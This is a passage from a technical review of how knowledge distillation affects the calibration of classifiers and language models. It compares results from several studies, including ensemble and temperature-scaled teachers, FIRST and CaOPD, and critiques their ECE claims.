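The second experiment compared complete recipes. The main teacher was an ensemble of two RoBERTa models, each with its own temperature scaling, which learned its temperatures instead of using one constant. The student was a single RoBERTa trained on the teacher's probabilities. To test calibration on unfamiliar data, Guo and colleagues trained each model on one task and tested it on another of the same type, for example on a different set of paraphrases. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over tasks. The last column shows the out-of-domain result after further correction by the scaling-binning calibrator, which fits a smooth curve to the model's confidence on familiar held-out data and then rounds the results into bins.

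| Model | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain, with further correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one fine-tuned RoBERTa | 5.80 | 19.30 | 17.83 |
| Baseline with temperature scaling | 4.39 | 16.35 | 17.55 |
| Ensemble of two, no temperature scaling | 6.10 | 16.61 | 14.39 |
| Teacher: ensemble of two with temperature scaling | 4.51 | 15.39 | 14.82 |
| Student of this teacher | 5.66 | 17.17 | 14.50 |
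| Student of an ensemble without temperature scaling | 6.13 | 19.89 | 17.40 |
| Student of one temperature-scaled model | 5.90 | 17.40 | 16.70 |

Out of domain, the student closed a little over half of the gap between the baseline and the teacher, using the same amount of computation as the baseline. Most of the benefit came from the teacher's temperature scaling. A student distilled from an ensemble without temperature scaling had an ECE of 19.89, no better than the baseline, even though the ensemble itself was clearly better calibrated.

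Guo and colleagues summarise this with a transfer rate, the share of an ingredient's improvement to the teacher that appears in the student. The median rate over their calibration measures was 40.8% for ensembling and 111.2% for temperature scaling. A rate above 100% means that the ingredient improved the students' calibration more than the teachers'. The rates vary a lot between measures. The average ECE values in the table above imply rates of about 24% for ensembling and 223% for temperature scaling. The ranking of the two ingredients therefore seems more trustworthy than either percentage.

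The out-of-domain test was also very hard. Every task had two possible answers, but average accuracy was only 53.5% for the baseline and 55.1% for the student. Models trained on WNLI, a tiny inference task, had exactly the same accuracy under every recipe, which suggests that they had learned to always give the same answer. The student had a lower ECE than the baseline in 10 of the 11 combinations of training and test task, but the researchers ran each recipe only once. The improvement is mostly in how confident a model is when it does little better than guessing. That matters for safety, but the result might differ under a milder shift.

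A more basic limit, for questions about compression, is that the student was exactly as large as the baseline and each member of the teacher. The experiments show that calibration can pass from teacher to student through the teacher's probabilities, but not that it survives when the student has half as many layers.

### Inherited overconfidence

A student trained on its teacher's probabilities can learn incorrect probabilities. Brown and Russell (2026) observed this in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*. Their student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a BERT-style model with 86 million parameters, and their teacher was the much larger language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used AQuA-RAT, a dataset of algebra word problems with five answer choices each. One student was trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to the answer letters.

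The researchers suspected that the teacher's hidden states held better information than its final answers, so they trained a probe, a small network that predicts the correct answer from the hidden states of all the teacher's layers. They then trained a second student on the probe's probabilities.

| | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5 | 44.7 | 29.8 |
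| Student of the teacher's output probabilities | 48 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Probe on the teacher's hidden states | 52 | 50.3 | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe's probabilities | 35.5 | 29.4 | 6.1 |

The difference in the last column can be smaller than the ECE, because averaging first lets overconfidence in some answers cancel underconfidence in others. If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and gets 70% right in both halves, the difference is zero but the ECE is 20%. The difference can never exceed the ECE, so the ordinary student's ECE on this test was at least about 21%, which is very poor. The figure of 6.1 for the probe's student does not guarantee that it was well calibrated.

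It is also unclear how much of the student's overconfidence came from the teacher. Brown and Russell gave the true labels a weight of 0.3 in the loss, and training on labels can cause overconfidence by itself. They report the accuracy of a student trained only on labels (29.3%) but not its confidence, which is needed to tell the two causes apart. Neither distilled student's accuracy was far above the 20% expected from guessing. The probe had also been trained on this task's labels and the teacher had not, so the comparison between hidden states and outputs is also a comparison between a model trained on the task and one that was not.

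Image classifiers provide a cleaner test of the mechanism. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) compared two ways of using temperature during training, with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. When both the teacher's and the student's logits were divided by the temperature, as in the standard recipe, the students' ECE was almost identical to the teacher's. When only the teacher's logits were divided, the students were generally much better calibrated than the teacher.

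The algebra from the first section explains the difference. When both models' logits are divided by the same temperature during training, a student that matches its teacher perfectly is as overconfident as the teacher at $T=1$. If only the teacher's logits are divided, the student learns to produce the softened probabilities directly and still produces them after training. Guo and colleagues made the same change in a variant of their method, applying a temperature only to the teacher and choosing it on held-out data. This lowered the student's out-of-domain ECE from 17.17 to 15.52, close to the original teacher's 15.39.

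A student's overconfidence can differ from its teacher's. There is less reason to expect a match when the student imitates the teacher's internal representations instead of its probabilities. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) found that such students were slightly less overconfident than their teachers on images. Adding a projector, an extra layer that translates the student's representation into the teacher's, lowered their ECE considerably further. The researchers conjecture that a student with a projector doesn't have to copy the teacher's representation exactly. In the other direction, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found overconfident students among language models that learned only a small teacher's most probable token. Huang illustrates a calibration mismatch between a large teacher and a small student with reliability diagrams, which plot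 accuracy against confidence bin by bin.

### Softening the teacher first

If students inherit overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to correct it in the teacher before distillation. *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration* (2021) examined an early version of this idea to address why larger, more accurate teachers do not always produce more accurate students. It found that larger teachers could be too confident for students to imitate well. After a simple calibration, larger teachers did produce better students.

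Kim, Park and colleagues examined the link between teacher calibration and student accuracy with 17 teachers and two small student networks on CIFAR-100. They measured the teachers' calibration with adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that uses the probabilities of all classes and puts the same number of predictions in each bin. The teachers' calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy among students of one type and 90% among those of the other, while the teachers' accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. The teachers also differ in size and design, so this correlation alone doesn't establish that their calibration affects student accuracy.

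The researchers then intervened on calibration directly. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the teacher in the usual way.
2. Divide its logits by 1.5, which softens its probabilities without changing its answers.
3. Distil as usual, with a temperature of 4 for both models on CIFAR-100, a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's probabilities and 0.1 on the labels.

In effect, the teacher's logits are divided by 6 and the student's by 4. A student that matched perfectly would have logits equal to the teacher's divided by 1.5, so its outputs at $T=1$ would match the teacher's at $T=1.5$.

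Kim, Park and colleagues also explain why softening could raise the student's accuracy. They treat an overconfident teacher's probabilities, which are close to a label with 100% on one class, as a mixture of a share $k$ of that label and a share $1-k$ of well-calibrated probabilities. If the distillation term has weight $\lambda$, the student trains with a total weight of $1-\lambda+\lambda k$ on the label and $\lambda(1-k)$ on the well-calibrated probabilities. With $\lambda=0.9$ and $k=0.5$, the weight on the well-calibrated probabilities is 0.45, compared with 0.9 when $k=0$. This approximation assumes that the teacher's most probable class is the correct one, which is usually true on its own training data.

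For two pairs of networks they report calibration as well as accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's overconfident ECE | Student's overconfident ECE | Student's underconfident ECE | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1, ordinary | 9.27 | 16.88 | 0.00 | 72.69 |
| The same, softened teacher | 1.16 | 8.49 | 0.26 | 73.66 |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2, ordinary | 11.20 | 11.13 | 0.00 | 75.33 |
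| The same, softened teacher | 2.44 | 2.86 | 0.71 | 75.85 |

WRN-16-2 is a shallower version of its teacher, and its ECE stayed close to the teacher's in both conditions. ShuffleNetV1 has a different design from its teacher and was much more overconfident than its teacher in both. Softening the teacher helped both students, but ShuffleNetV1 still had an overconfident ECE of 8.49% when its teacher was nearly calibrated, so a calibrated teacher does not guarantee a calibrated student. Unlike those of Guo and colleagues, these results come from students that are smaller than their teachers.

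The accuracy gains were mostly under one percentage point when teacher and student had similar designs. They were larger for some other pairs, and one pair became slightly worse. On ImageNet, a MobileNet student of a ResNet-50 teacher improved from 68.58% with ordinary distillation to 71.55%. Without a teacher, it had reached 68.87%, slightly more than with ordinary distillation.

This procedure is "calibrating" only in a loose sense, since the researchers used a default value of 1.5 instead of fitting it to held-out data. In the first pair, softening made the teacher somewhat underconfident and raised its adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, yet the student's error fell. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher counteracts the labels, which always assign 100% to one class. If they are right, the best-calibrated teacher need not produce the best-calibrated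 student. All of these measurements used ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the benefit holds on shifted data.

An uncalibrated teacher may still produce a calibrated student if the training data are altered. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra (2023) distilled students on altered images, such as images with a missing patch or blends of two photographs, and reported that they were calibrated on four image datasets without a loss of accuracy.

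### Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation

A single temperature softens every prediction by the same rule. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* that a teacher should be uncertain only where the task is hard, and that the student shouldn't copy the teacher's mistakes. Their method, Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation, changes how the teacher is trained and then edits its probabilities.

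During the teacher's training, the loss on an input with correct class $y$ is

$$L=\lambda_{1}\bigl[-\log q_y\bigr]+\lambda_{2}\bigl[-(1-q_y)^{\gamma}\log q_y\bigr]-\lambda_{3}\,w\,H(q)$$

where $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $H(q)$ for their entropy. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is a focal loss, which concentrates on difficult inputs. With $\gamma=10$, as in the main experiments, the factor $(1-q_y)^\gamma$ is about 0.1 when the correct class has a probability of 0.2, and practically zero when it has a probability of 0.9. The last term rewards the teacher for spreading out its probabilities. Its weight $w$ is large when the correct class has a low probability and small otherwise, so the teacher can remain confident on easy inputs.

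Before distillation, when the teacher's top prediction for a training input is wrong, the method moves some probability from that class to the correct one. It moves either half the wrong class's probability or 0.7 times the difference between the two classes' probabilities, whichever is smaller. For example, if the teacher gives the wrong class 0.8, the correct class 0.1 and a third class 0.1, these amounts are 0.40 and 0.49, so the method moves 0.40. The student then trains on 0.4 for the wrong class, 0.5 for the correct class and 0.1 for the third. The third class's probability doesn't change, so the student still receives the teacher's information about it.

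The researchers distilled a 12-layer BERT into six-layer and four-layer students on five text datasets, ranging from 4 classes of news story to 150 types of request. The four-layer student gained most, with an average accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary distillation from output probabilities. On Banking77, which sorts questions to a bank into 77 types, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.2%. The six-layer student matched the teacher's average of 94.3%. The method made little difference on two-class tasks, as one would expect, because the teacher can provide information about only one wrong answer.

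The evidence on calibration is much less favourable than the method's name suggests. The main comparison computes ECE over wrong predictions only. Every bin therefore has zero accuracy, so this "ECE" is the average confidence of the wrong answers, and any method that lowers confidence everywhere will improve it. Kim, Kim and colleagues also report ECE over all predictions. The table compares their method with AD-KD, an earlier distillation method.

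| Dataset | Wrong predictions only: AD-KD | Wrong predictions only: new method | All predictions: AD-KD | All predictions: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.791 | 0.277 | 0.039 | 0.359 |
| CLINC150 | 0.730 | 0.236 | 0.021 | 0.394 |
| TREC | 0.950 | 0.566 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| MASSIVE | 0.833 | 0.586 | 0.074 | 0.101 |
| AG News | 0.865 | 0.801 | 0.027 | 0.061 |

By the ordinary definition, the new method had a higher ECE than AD-KD and the two other distillation methods in the comparison on all five datasets, because its students are underconfident. On Banking77 they are right more than 90% of the time, so an ECE of 0.359 implies an average confidence between 55% and 60%. Kim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge the increase and argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence. That is often true, but a system that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a reviewer would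 send many correct ones.

The student's confidence seems to rank answers well. On Banking77, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary distillation. Applying a temperature below 1, fitted on held-out data, would probably correct much of the underconfidence and keep most of this advantage, but the researchers did not try it.

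The paper's abstract describes the students as better calibrated under shift, but the experiments on unfamiliar data tested whether the uncertainty of models trained on Banking77 could distinguish bank questions from texts in other datasets. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the bank questions, the new method also accepted 24% of the texts from CLINC150, a broader set of requests, compared with 30% for AD-KD. For MASSIVE, the figures were 20% and 30%. This ability is useful for rejecting inputs that a model should never have received, but the results are not evidence about ECE, because a text from another dataset has no correct answer among the 77 classes.

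### Recalibrating the student instead

All of these remedies require a new round of distillation, and some also require a new teacher. A developer with held-out labels could instead distil as usual and then apply temperature scaling to the student. This takes little computation and, as in the worked example, can remove nearly all the ECE on familiar data.

*Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (Reich, Mueller and Andrews, 2020) reports a similar comparison, using a multilingual version of BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in German text. Most words are not names, so a model that was right about those words would look well calibrated however it handled the names. The researchers therefore computed a "balanced" ECE from the most confident predictions for each type of name. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its reported names that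 are right.

| Model | Balanced ECE (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 8.54 | 81.68 |
| Single model with temperature scaling | 4.10 | 81.68 |
| Student of a nine-model ensemble | 5.69 | 82.86 |
| Student of the temperature-scaled ensemble | 3.65 | 84.27 |

Temperature scaling a single model improved calibration more than distilling from an ensemble of nine models. Distilling from the temperature-scaled ensemble was slightly better still, and it raised F1, which temperature scaling a single model cannot do. Reich and colleagues point out that ensemble distillation without temperature scaling needs no recalibration set, so it remains useful when a developer has no labelled data to spare.

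The in-domain results of Guo and colleagues support the same conclusion. With temperature scaling, the baseline had an ECE of 4.39%, compared with 5.66% for the main student and 4.93% for the variant with a tuned teacher temperature. If the deployment data resemble the recalibration set, there is little reason to choose an elaborate form of distillation just to reduce ECE.

The case for recalibration is weaker on unfamiliar data, because the correction depends on how often the model was right on the recalibration set. In the worked example, temperature scaling lowered the student's confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. If a shift reduces the accuracy of those answers to 70%, the corrected confidence is still 18 points too high. In Guo and colleagues' out-of-domain tests, the temperature-scaled baseline had an ECE of 16.35%, between the main student at 17.17% and the tuned variant at 15.52%. The further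 correction on familiar data lowered the main student's ECE to 14.50% and the tuned variant's to 14.62%, but raised the baseline's to 17.55%. So on these tasks, distillation from a calibrated teacher gave the student a benefit that later recalibration did not give an ordinary model, although the models' near-chance accuracy makes it hard to say how general this is.

In both of these comparisons, the student is as large as a single teacher model. For smaller students, the relevant experiment would apply temperature scaling to Kim, Park and colleagues' ordinary ShuffleNetV1 and compare it with the softened teacher's student, but they did not run it. The ordinary student had an ECE of 16.88%, all of it from overconfidence, while the softened teacher's student had a total ECE of 8.74%. A single temperature might well bring the ordinary student's ECE below 8.74%, but its accuracy would stay at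 72.69%, about one point below that of the softened teacher's student.

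## Confidence in distilled generative language models

A classifier's confidence is the probability of the class it picks. A generative model produces a probability for every token it writes, but none of these is the probability that the answer as a whole is right. Researchers use three substitutes:

- Token probability: the probability that the model gives to the answer word, or to the whole text.
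- Agreement: the share of several sampled replies that reach the same answer.
- Stated confidence: a number that the model writes because the prompt asks for one.

Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely for a single question. *FIRST* (Shum, Xu et al., 2024) asked several models whether Oslo or Helsinki is farther north. Helsinki is, by about a quarter of a degree. Suppose that a model reasons for a few sentences, answers "Oslo" and adds "Confidence: 0.95". The values below are invented.

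| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of the word "Oslo", given the reasoning before it | 0.99 |
| Probability of the complete reply | 0.0001 |
| Share of ten sampled replies that answer "Oslo" | 0.60 |
| Confidence written in the reply | 0.95 |

The word "Oslo" has a high probability because the reasoning has already led to it. If the reasoning had led to Helsinki, "Helsinki" might have had a probability of 0.99 instead. The complete reply has a tiny probability because the model could have phrased the same answer in thousands of ways. Sampling ten replies repeats the reasoning each time, which shows that the model often reaches the other answer. The written 0.95 is more generated text and need not match any of the other values.

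Experimenters can compute the expected calibration error (ECE) for any confidence measure on a scale from 0 to 1, provided they can mark each answer right or wrong. Marking is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for a paragraph that is partly right.

The measures also differ in how practical they are. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that most commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, and that sampling several replies multiplies the cost of every query. Stated confidence needs only one reply and works with any model. Because distillation can affect one measure without affecting the others, evidence about token probabilities doesn't settle whether a model's stated confidence is reliable.

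### Miscalibration caused by fine-tuning

Shum and colleagues studied token probabilities. They found that ordinary fine-tuning left models overconfident in their most probable token and underconfident in the next few. A fine-tuned teacher has the same fault, so they expected its students to inherit it. Their method, FIRST, tries to correct the teacher's probabilities first:

1. Fine-tune the teacher on the training data.
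2. At each position in the training text, store the teacher's probabilities for its five most probable tokens only. Together these held more than 95% of the probability on average. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this means storing about 10,000 times fewer values.
3. Soften the five probabilities, with the amount of softening chosen to minimise ECE on validation data.
4. Train the student to match the softened probabilities.

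The researchers call the third step temperature scaling, but their formula differs from the usual one. It divides the probabilities by a constant $c$, not the logits:

$$P'_i=\frac{e^{P_i/c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{P_j/c}}$$

With $c=0.3$, the paper's example of a fitted value, a top probability of 0.90 becomes about 0.82, and a probability of 1 becomes 0.875. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, the formula therefore caps the confidence that the student learns from.

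The table shows results for a Llama 2 teacher with 13 billion parameters and students with 7 billion. Each cell gives ECE, then accuracy, in percent. For the last two columns, the researchers trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, so the test tasks were new to the models.

| | CommonsenseQA | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA, unfamiliar | OpenBookQA, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
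| Teacher | 12.0 / 81.6 | 6.8 / 89.7 | 20.8 / 65.7 | 28.7 / 58.3 |
| Fine-tuned small model | 14.0 / 76.8 | 8.4 / 87.5 | 21.2 / 50.0 | 30.1 / 45.6 |
| Ordinary distillation | 10.9 / 80.0 | 4.0 / 85.3 | 7.7 / 50.9 | 12.5 / 46.6 |
| FIRST | 6.3 / 80.3 | 1.4 / 87.9 | 5.5 / 51.4 | 8.1 / 49.5 |

Much of the improvement came from distillation itself. Ordinary distillation had a lower ECE than fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons across three model families and four tests. On the unfamiliar tasks, the Llama 2 student was also far better calibrated than its teacher, which doesn't fit the idea that students simply inherit a teacher's miscalibration. FIRST reduced ECE further in 11 of the 12 comparisons and matched ordinary distillation in the other.

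Shum and colleagues fitted a softening constant for the teacher but did not test the fine-tuned small model with temperature scaling, a simple control that might have removed much of its ECE on the familiar tasks. Their ECE also covers only questions that the model answers with a single token, such as a letter. On the Oslo question, the fine-tuned model, the distilled model and the FIRST model all gave the wrong answer, "Oslo", with confidences of 0.92, 0.83 and 0.52 respectively.

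### Students trained on one answer per prompt

FIRST requires the teacher's probabilities. Developers who only have the teacher's text usually train the student on one response to each prompt, which hides how much the teacher's responses vary. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trace three sources of randomness in this process: variation in the teacher's responses to the same prompt, variation in the student's starting weights, and sampling of the trained student's output.

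Inter-student uncertainty is a measure of the variation between separately distilled students, and intra-student uncertainty is a measure of the variation in a single student's output. Ideally, separately distilled students would agree with one another, and each student's output would be as varied as the teacher's.

Suppose a teacher answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, an entropy of 1 bit. A developer samples one answer, trains a student on it, and repeats this many times with new students. Half the students learn to answer "yes" 90% of the time, and the other half "no" 90% of the time. Each student has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so it is too certain, and the students disagree with one another.

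Cui and Pei express this as an inequality. If $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution, $p_S$ a student's, $H$ entropy and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over students, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)]\le H(\mathbb{E}[p_S])\le H(p_T)$$

The left-hand inequality always holds, because the entropy of an average of distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies. The right-hand one is an assumption, and the argument also depends on the student fitting individual examples closely. If the training data contain thousands of similar prompts, each with its own random answer, a student that learns the general pattern can recover the teacher's 50–50 split.

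The evidence from language models is mixed. Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. In 1,000 responses from each model, the student's output varied less than the teacher's. But in another experiment, with 20 students trained on identical teacher responses, the students' output varied slightly more than the teacher's. They explain that the inequality does not apply there because the teacher's responses were fixed. They also found that distillation made output more varied than fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers did. The average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt was between 0.666 and 0.686 for students distilled from single responses, compared with 0.505 for a fine-tuned student.

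Cui and Pei's classification experiments provide clearer evidence that discarding the teacher's probabilities makes a student too certain. They trained students only on the class that the teacher considered most probable. On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type from map data, a logistic-regression teacher and student had almost the same accuracy (71.75% and 71.69%), but average entropy fell from 0.80 for the teacher to 0.41 for the student. For neural networks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Cui and Pei call these differences insignificant because the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap, but those standard deviations measure how much entropy varies between test items. With 10,000 items, each average is accurate to within about 0.01, so the fall is far too large to be sampling noise. On some easier datasets, where the teacher was rarely uncertain, the difference was small or the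 student had higher entropy.

Cui and Pei propose two corrections. The simpler one is to use several teacher responses per prompt. In linear regression, averaging $k$ responses divides the variance of the training target by $k$. The other combines the teacher's estimate with the student's and gives more weight to the less variable one. If the teacher's variance is 1 and the student's is 3, the teacher gets a weight of 0.75, the student gets 0.25, and the combined variance is 0.75. This weighting minimises variance, but not necessarily error, because a student that is consistently wrong has a low variance and so gets a large weight.

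Text can't be averaged like numbers, so the basic version for language models trains the student on all $k$ responses with equal weight. Training on five responses instead of one raised the similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353, and variance weighting raised it to 0.365. The students' variability also followed the teacher's more closely from prompt to prompt, with $R^2$ rising from 0.071 to 0.152. But a student fine-tuned without a teacher already had an $R^2$ of 0.151, and the variation between students did not fall. These experiments measure spread, so they don't show whether the students' confidence matched their accuracy.

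### Teachers that have seen the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied stated confidence after on-policy self-distillation, in which the student trains on its own replies. The teacher and student are the same model, but the student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives a "privileged context" containing help that won't be available when the model is used.

They tested two such methods. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt includes a correct demonstration from the dataset. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model attempts each question several times, a program checks the attempts, and the teacher's prompt includes a successful one. In both methods, the student learns to imitate the teacher's reasoning and, when the reply ends with a stated confidence, the teacher's confidence as well, although the student will not have the demonstration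 or successful attempt that the teacher had.

For a question $x$ and a privileged context $z$, let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the student answers correctly, and let $\mu_T(x,z)$ be the probability that the teacher, which also sees $z$, answers correctly. A calibrated student should state a confidence of $\mu(x)$. Zhang and colleagues prove three results about how the teacher's situation differs from the student's.

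They first show that the student can't work out $\mu_T(x,z)$ from the question alone. Its best estimate, in terms of squared error, is $\mu(x)$, and some error always remains:

$$\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_T(X,Z)-g(X))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\bigr]>0$$

Suppose a good hint raises the chance of success to 90%, a misleading hint lowers it to 10%, and the two are equally common. Without the hint, the best estimate is 50%, with an average squared error of 0.16. If the training data contain only good hints, the student learns from a teacher that succeeds 90% of the time, but without hints the student will succeed only 50% of the time. This illustrates their result on "optimism bias", that the teacher's average chance of success exceeds the student's whenever the contexts help.

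The remaining result concerns entropy. Writing $A$ for the reply and $I$ for mutual information, they use the identity

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X)$$

If two methods of solving a problem are equally likely and the demonstration shows which one to use, the teacher's uncertainty about the method falls from 1 bit to 0. Training with reverse KL then pushes the student to concentrate its probability on one method as well.

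These results make overconfidence plausible but do not prove that distillation causes it. The optimism result follows almost directly from the assumption that the contexts are helpful. None of the three results concerns the confidence number that the teacher would write, and a teacher given a demonstration could still write "0.6". A simpler possible explanation is that the SDFT teacher copied its confidence from the demonstrations Zhang and colleagues gave it, which ended with a confidence of 1.0. Removing only that number would show how much it matters, but the paper does not report such a test.

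### CaOPD

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), takes the reasoning from the teacher and the confidence from the student's own record. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The student answers the question several times without help, usually eight.
2. A program checks the answers and computes the share that are right.
3. The student writes another reply, and the method replaces the confidence at the end with this share. It makes the same replacement in the teacher's privileged context.
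4. Ordinary distillation continues on the edited reply.

If five of eight answers are right, the student learns to write 0.625 as its confidence. Accuracy hardly depended on the number of attempts, but calibration was poor with four or fewer. With one attempt, the target can only be 0 or 1, so the student never learns to express moderate confidence. SDPO already samples several attempts per question, so CaOPD adds almost no computation to it, while SDFT needs eight extra attempts. The finished model writes its confidence in a single reply.

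CaOPD sets the same confidence target for every answer to a given question. If the student gets a question right half the time, CaOPD teaches it to write 0.5 after both right and wrong answers. Such a student would be calibrated and could tell hard questions from easy ones, but the target doesn't teach it to recognise which of its answers to a question are wrong.

When no program can check the answers, Zhang and colleagues compare the student's attempts with an answer the same model gives when it has help. This works better than comparing the attempts with one another, which would teach a student that makes the same mistake eight times to be certain of it. In their SDFT experiments with Qwen3-8B, this version had almost the same ECE as the version with a checker (27.1% versus 26.6% on chemistry questions, and 24.0% versus 22.8% on tool use).

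### Stated confidence before and after

The main experiments tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were answering multiple-choice chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a user's request and filling in its inputs. Each cell gives accuracy, average stated confidence and ECE, in percent.

| | Before distillation | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
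|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 31.0 / 89.7 / 58.7 | 49.1 / 97.2 / 48.6 | 50.0 / 38.2 / 26.6 | 80.6 / 93.5 / 15.7 | 80.3 / 77.0 / 14.1 |
| Qwen, tools | 64.7 / 97.1 / 32.4 | 67.6 / 99.6 / 32.1 | 70.6 / 69.9 / 22.8 | 66.2 / 97.3 / 29.8 | 70.9 / 65.2 / 13.3 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 33.8 / 83.1 / 49.2 | 45.2 / 88.2 / 42.9 | 44.8 / 52.9 / 17.6 | 63.0 / 94.9 / 28.6 | 64.0 / 86.7 / 24.1 |
| Olmo, tools | 54.4 / 91.1 / 36.7 | 67.6 / 98.1 / 30.4 | 72.1 / 89.1 / 17.7 | 68.0 / 98.5 / 31.4 | 67.6 / 78.6 / 18.0 |

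Both distillation methods raised accuracy by more than they raised stated confidence in every row, so ECE and the gap between confidence and accuracy fell in all eight cases. These figures contradict Zhang and colleagues' own statement that distillation made overconfidence worse. The models did, however, remain badly overconfident after distillation.

The figures also give little reason to blame the teacher's extra information specifically. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers and uses no teacher. The GRPO models' ECE was close to that of the SDPO models in three of the four cases (16.9% compared with 15.7% for Qwen on chemistry, for instance) and higher in the fourth. Training for accuracy alone may be enough to leave a model overconfident, whatever the method.

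SDFT sometimes made the models worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer has a strictly higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For Qwen on the tool task, SDFT lowered this from 39.6% to 8.5%. The model wrote a confidence close to 1.0 almost every time, and the measure gives no credit for ties, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model was more confident in its mistakes than in its right answers. SDFT also lowered the figure for Olmo on chemistry, but raised it in the other two cases.

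CaOPD lowered ECE in every case, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. It raised the ranking measure from 8.5% to 55.5% for Qwen on the tool task with SDFT. But it did not always produce good calibration. On chemistry, it made Qwen underconfident with SDFT, and Olmo's stated confidence with SDPO was still 23 points above its accuracy. The improvement for Qwen on chemistry with SDPO was also small.

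RLCR and CAR are alternatives that use reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty for miscalibration. On chemistry, they gave Qwen an ECE of about 15%, similar to CaOPD's, but their accuracy was only 65.8% and 61.6%, compared with 80.3% for CaOPD. Zhang and colleagues did not test recalibrating the stated confidences on held-out answers, which would take the least compute but couldn't separate answers that all have a stated confidence of 1.0.

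The SDPO figures should be read with some caution because, in two cases, the reported ECE is smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For Olmo on chemistry, the ECE is 28.6 points and the gap is 31.9. This is impossible if both values come from the same predictions, so the researchers may have averaged over different runs.

### Loss of expressed doubt in further training and on new tasks

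Overconfidence was most extreme when the researchers trained Qwen with SDFT on chemistry and then on tool use. On the tool task, it got 64.7% of answers right but stated an average confidence of 99.9%. The ranking measure fell to zero, so no right answer had a higher confidence than any wrong one. With CaOPD, average confidence was 76.8%, accuracy was 66.2% and the ranking measure was 51.0%.

Zhang and colleagues call this "calibration forgetting", but they tested each model on the task it had learned last. They would have to retest the models on the earlier task to show forgetting.

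They also tested models on a task they had not been trained on. The table shows accuracy, average stated confidence and ECE, in percent.

| | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on tools, tested on chemistry | 36.7 / 96.1 / 59.9 | 44.3 / 33.4 / 35.8 |
| Olmo, trained on tools, tested on chemistry | 32.9 / 90.3 / 57.4 | 38.1 / 75.2 / 37.1 |
| Qwen, trained on chemistry, tested on tools | 66.2 / 99.1 / 32.9 | 64.7 / 95.4 / 30.7 |
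| Olmo, trained on chemistry, tested on tools | 50.0 / 87.2 / 38.1 | 54.4 / 86.4 / 32.0 |

CaOPD helped considerably when the models moved from tools to chemistry, but much less in the other direction. The researchers conclude that it teaches models a general skill, expressing uncertainty as an accurate number. The Qwen results don't fit that conclusion well, because the model became underconfident on chemistry and stayed almost certain on tools. On chemistry, its confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than with ordinary SDFT.

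Larger models were also overconfident under SDFT. In the Qwen3 family, average stated confidence stayed close to 1.0 at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also asked 12 commercial and open models the chemistry questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 71.9% accurate and 99.7% confident, but for Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the 12, accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they describe them as a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". The results also provide little evidence about distillation, because the companies don't publish their full training methods.

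Besides stating its confidence, a model can express doubt in its reasoning by writing that it is unsure, checking a step or trying another approach. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students learn the assured style of successful solutions, but they measured only the confidence number given at the end. They also ran the models with "thinking" mode switched off, so the experiments don't show whether self-distillation removes these expressions of doubt from a reasoning model, or whether losing them makes it worse on unfamiliar problems.

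### Skipping an uncertain teacher

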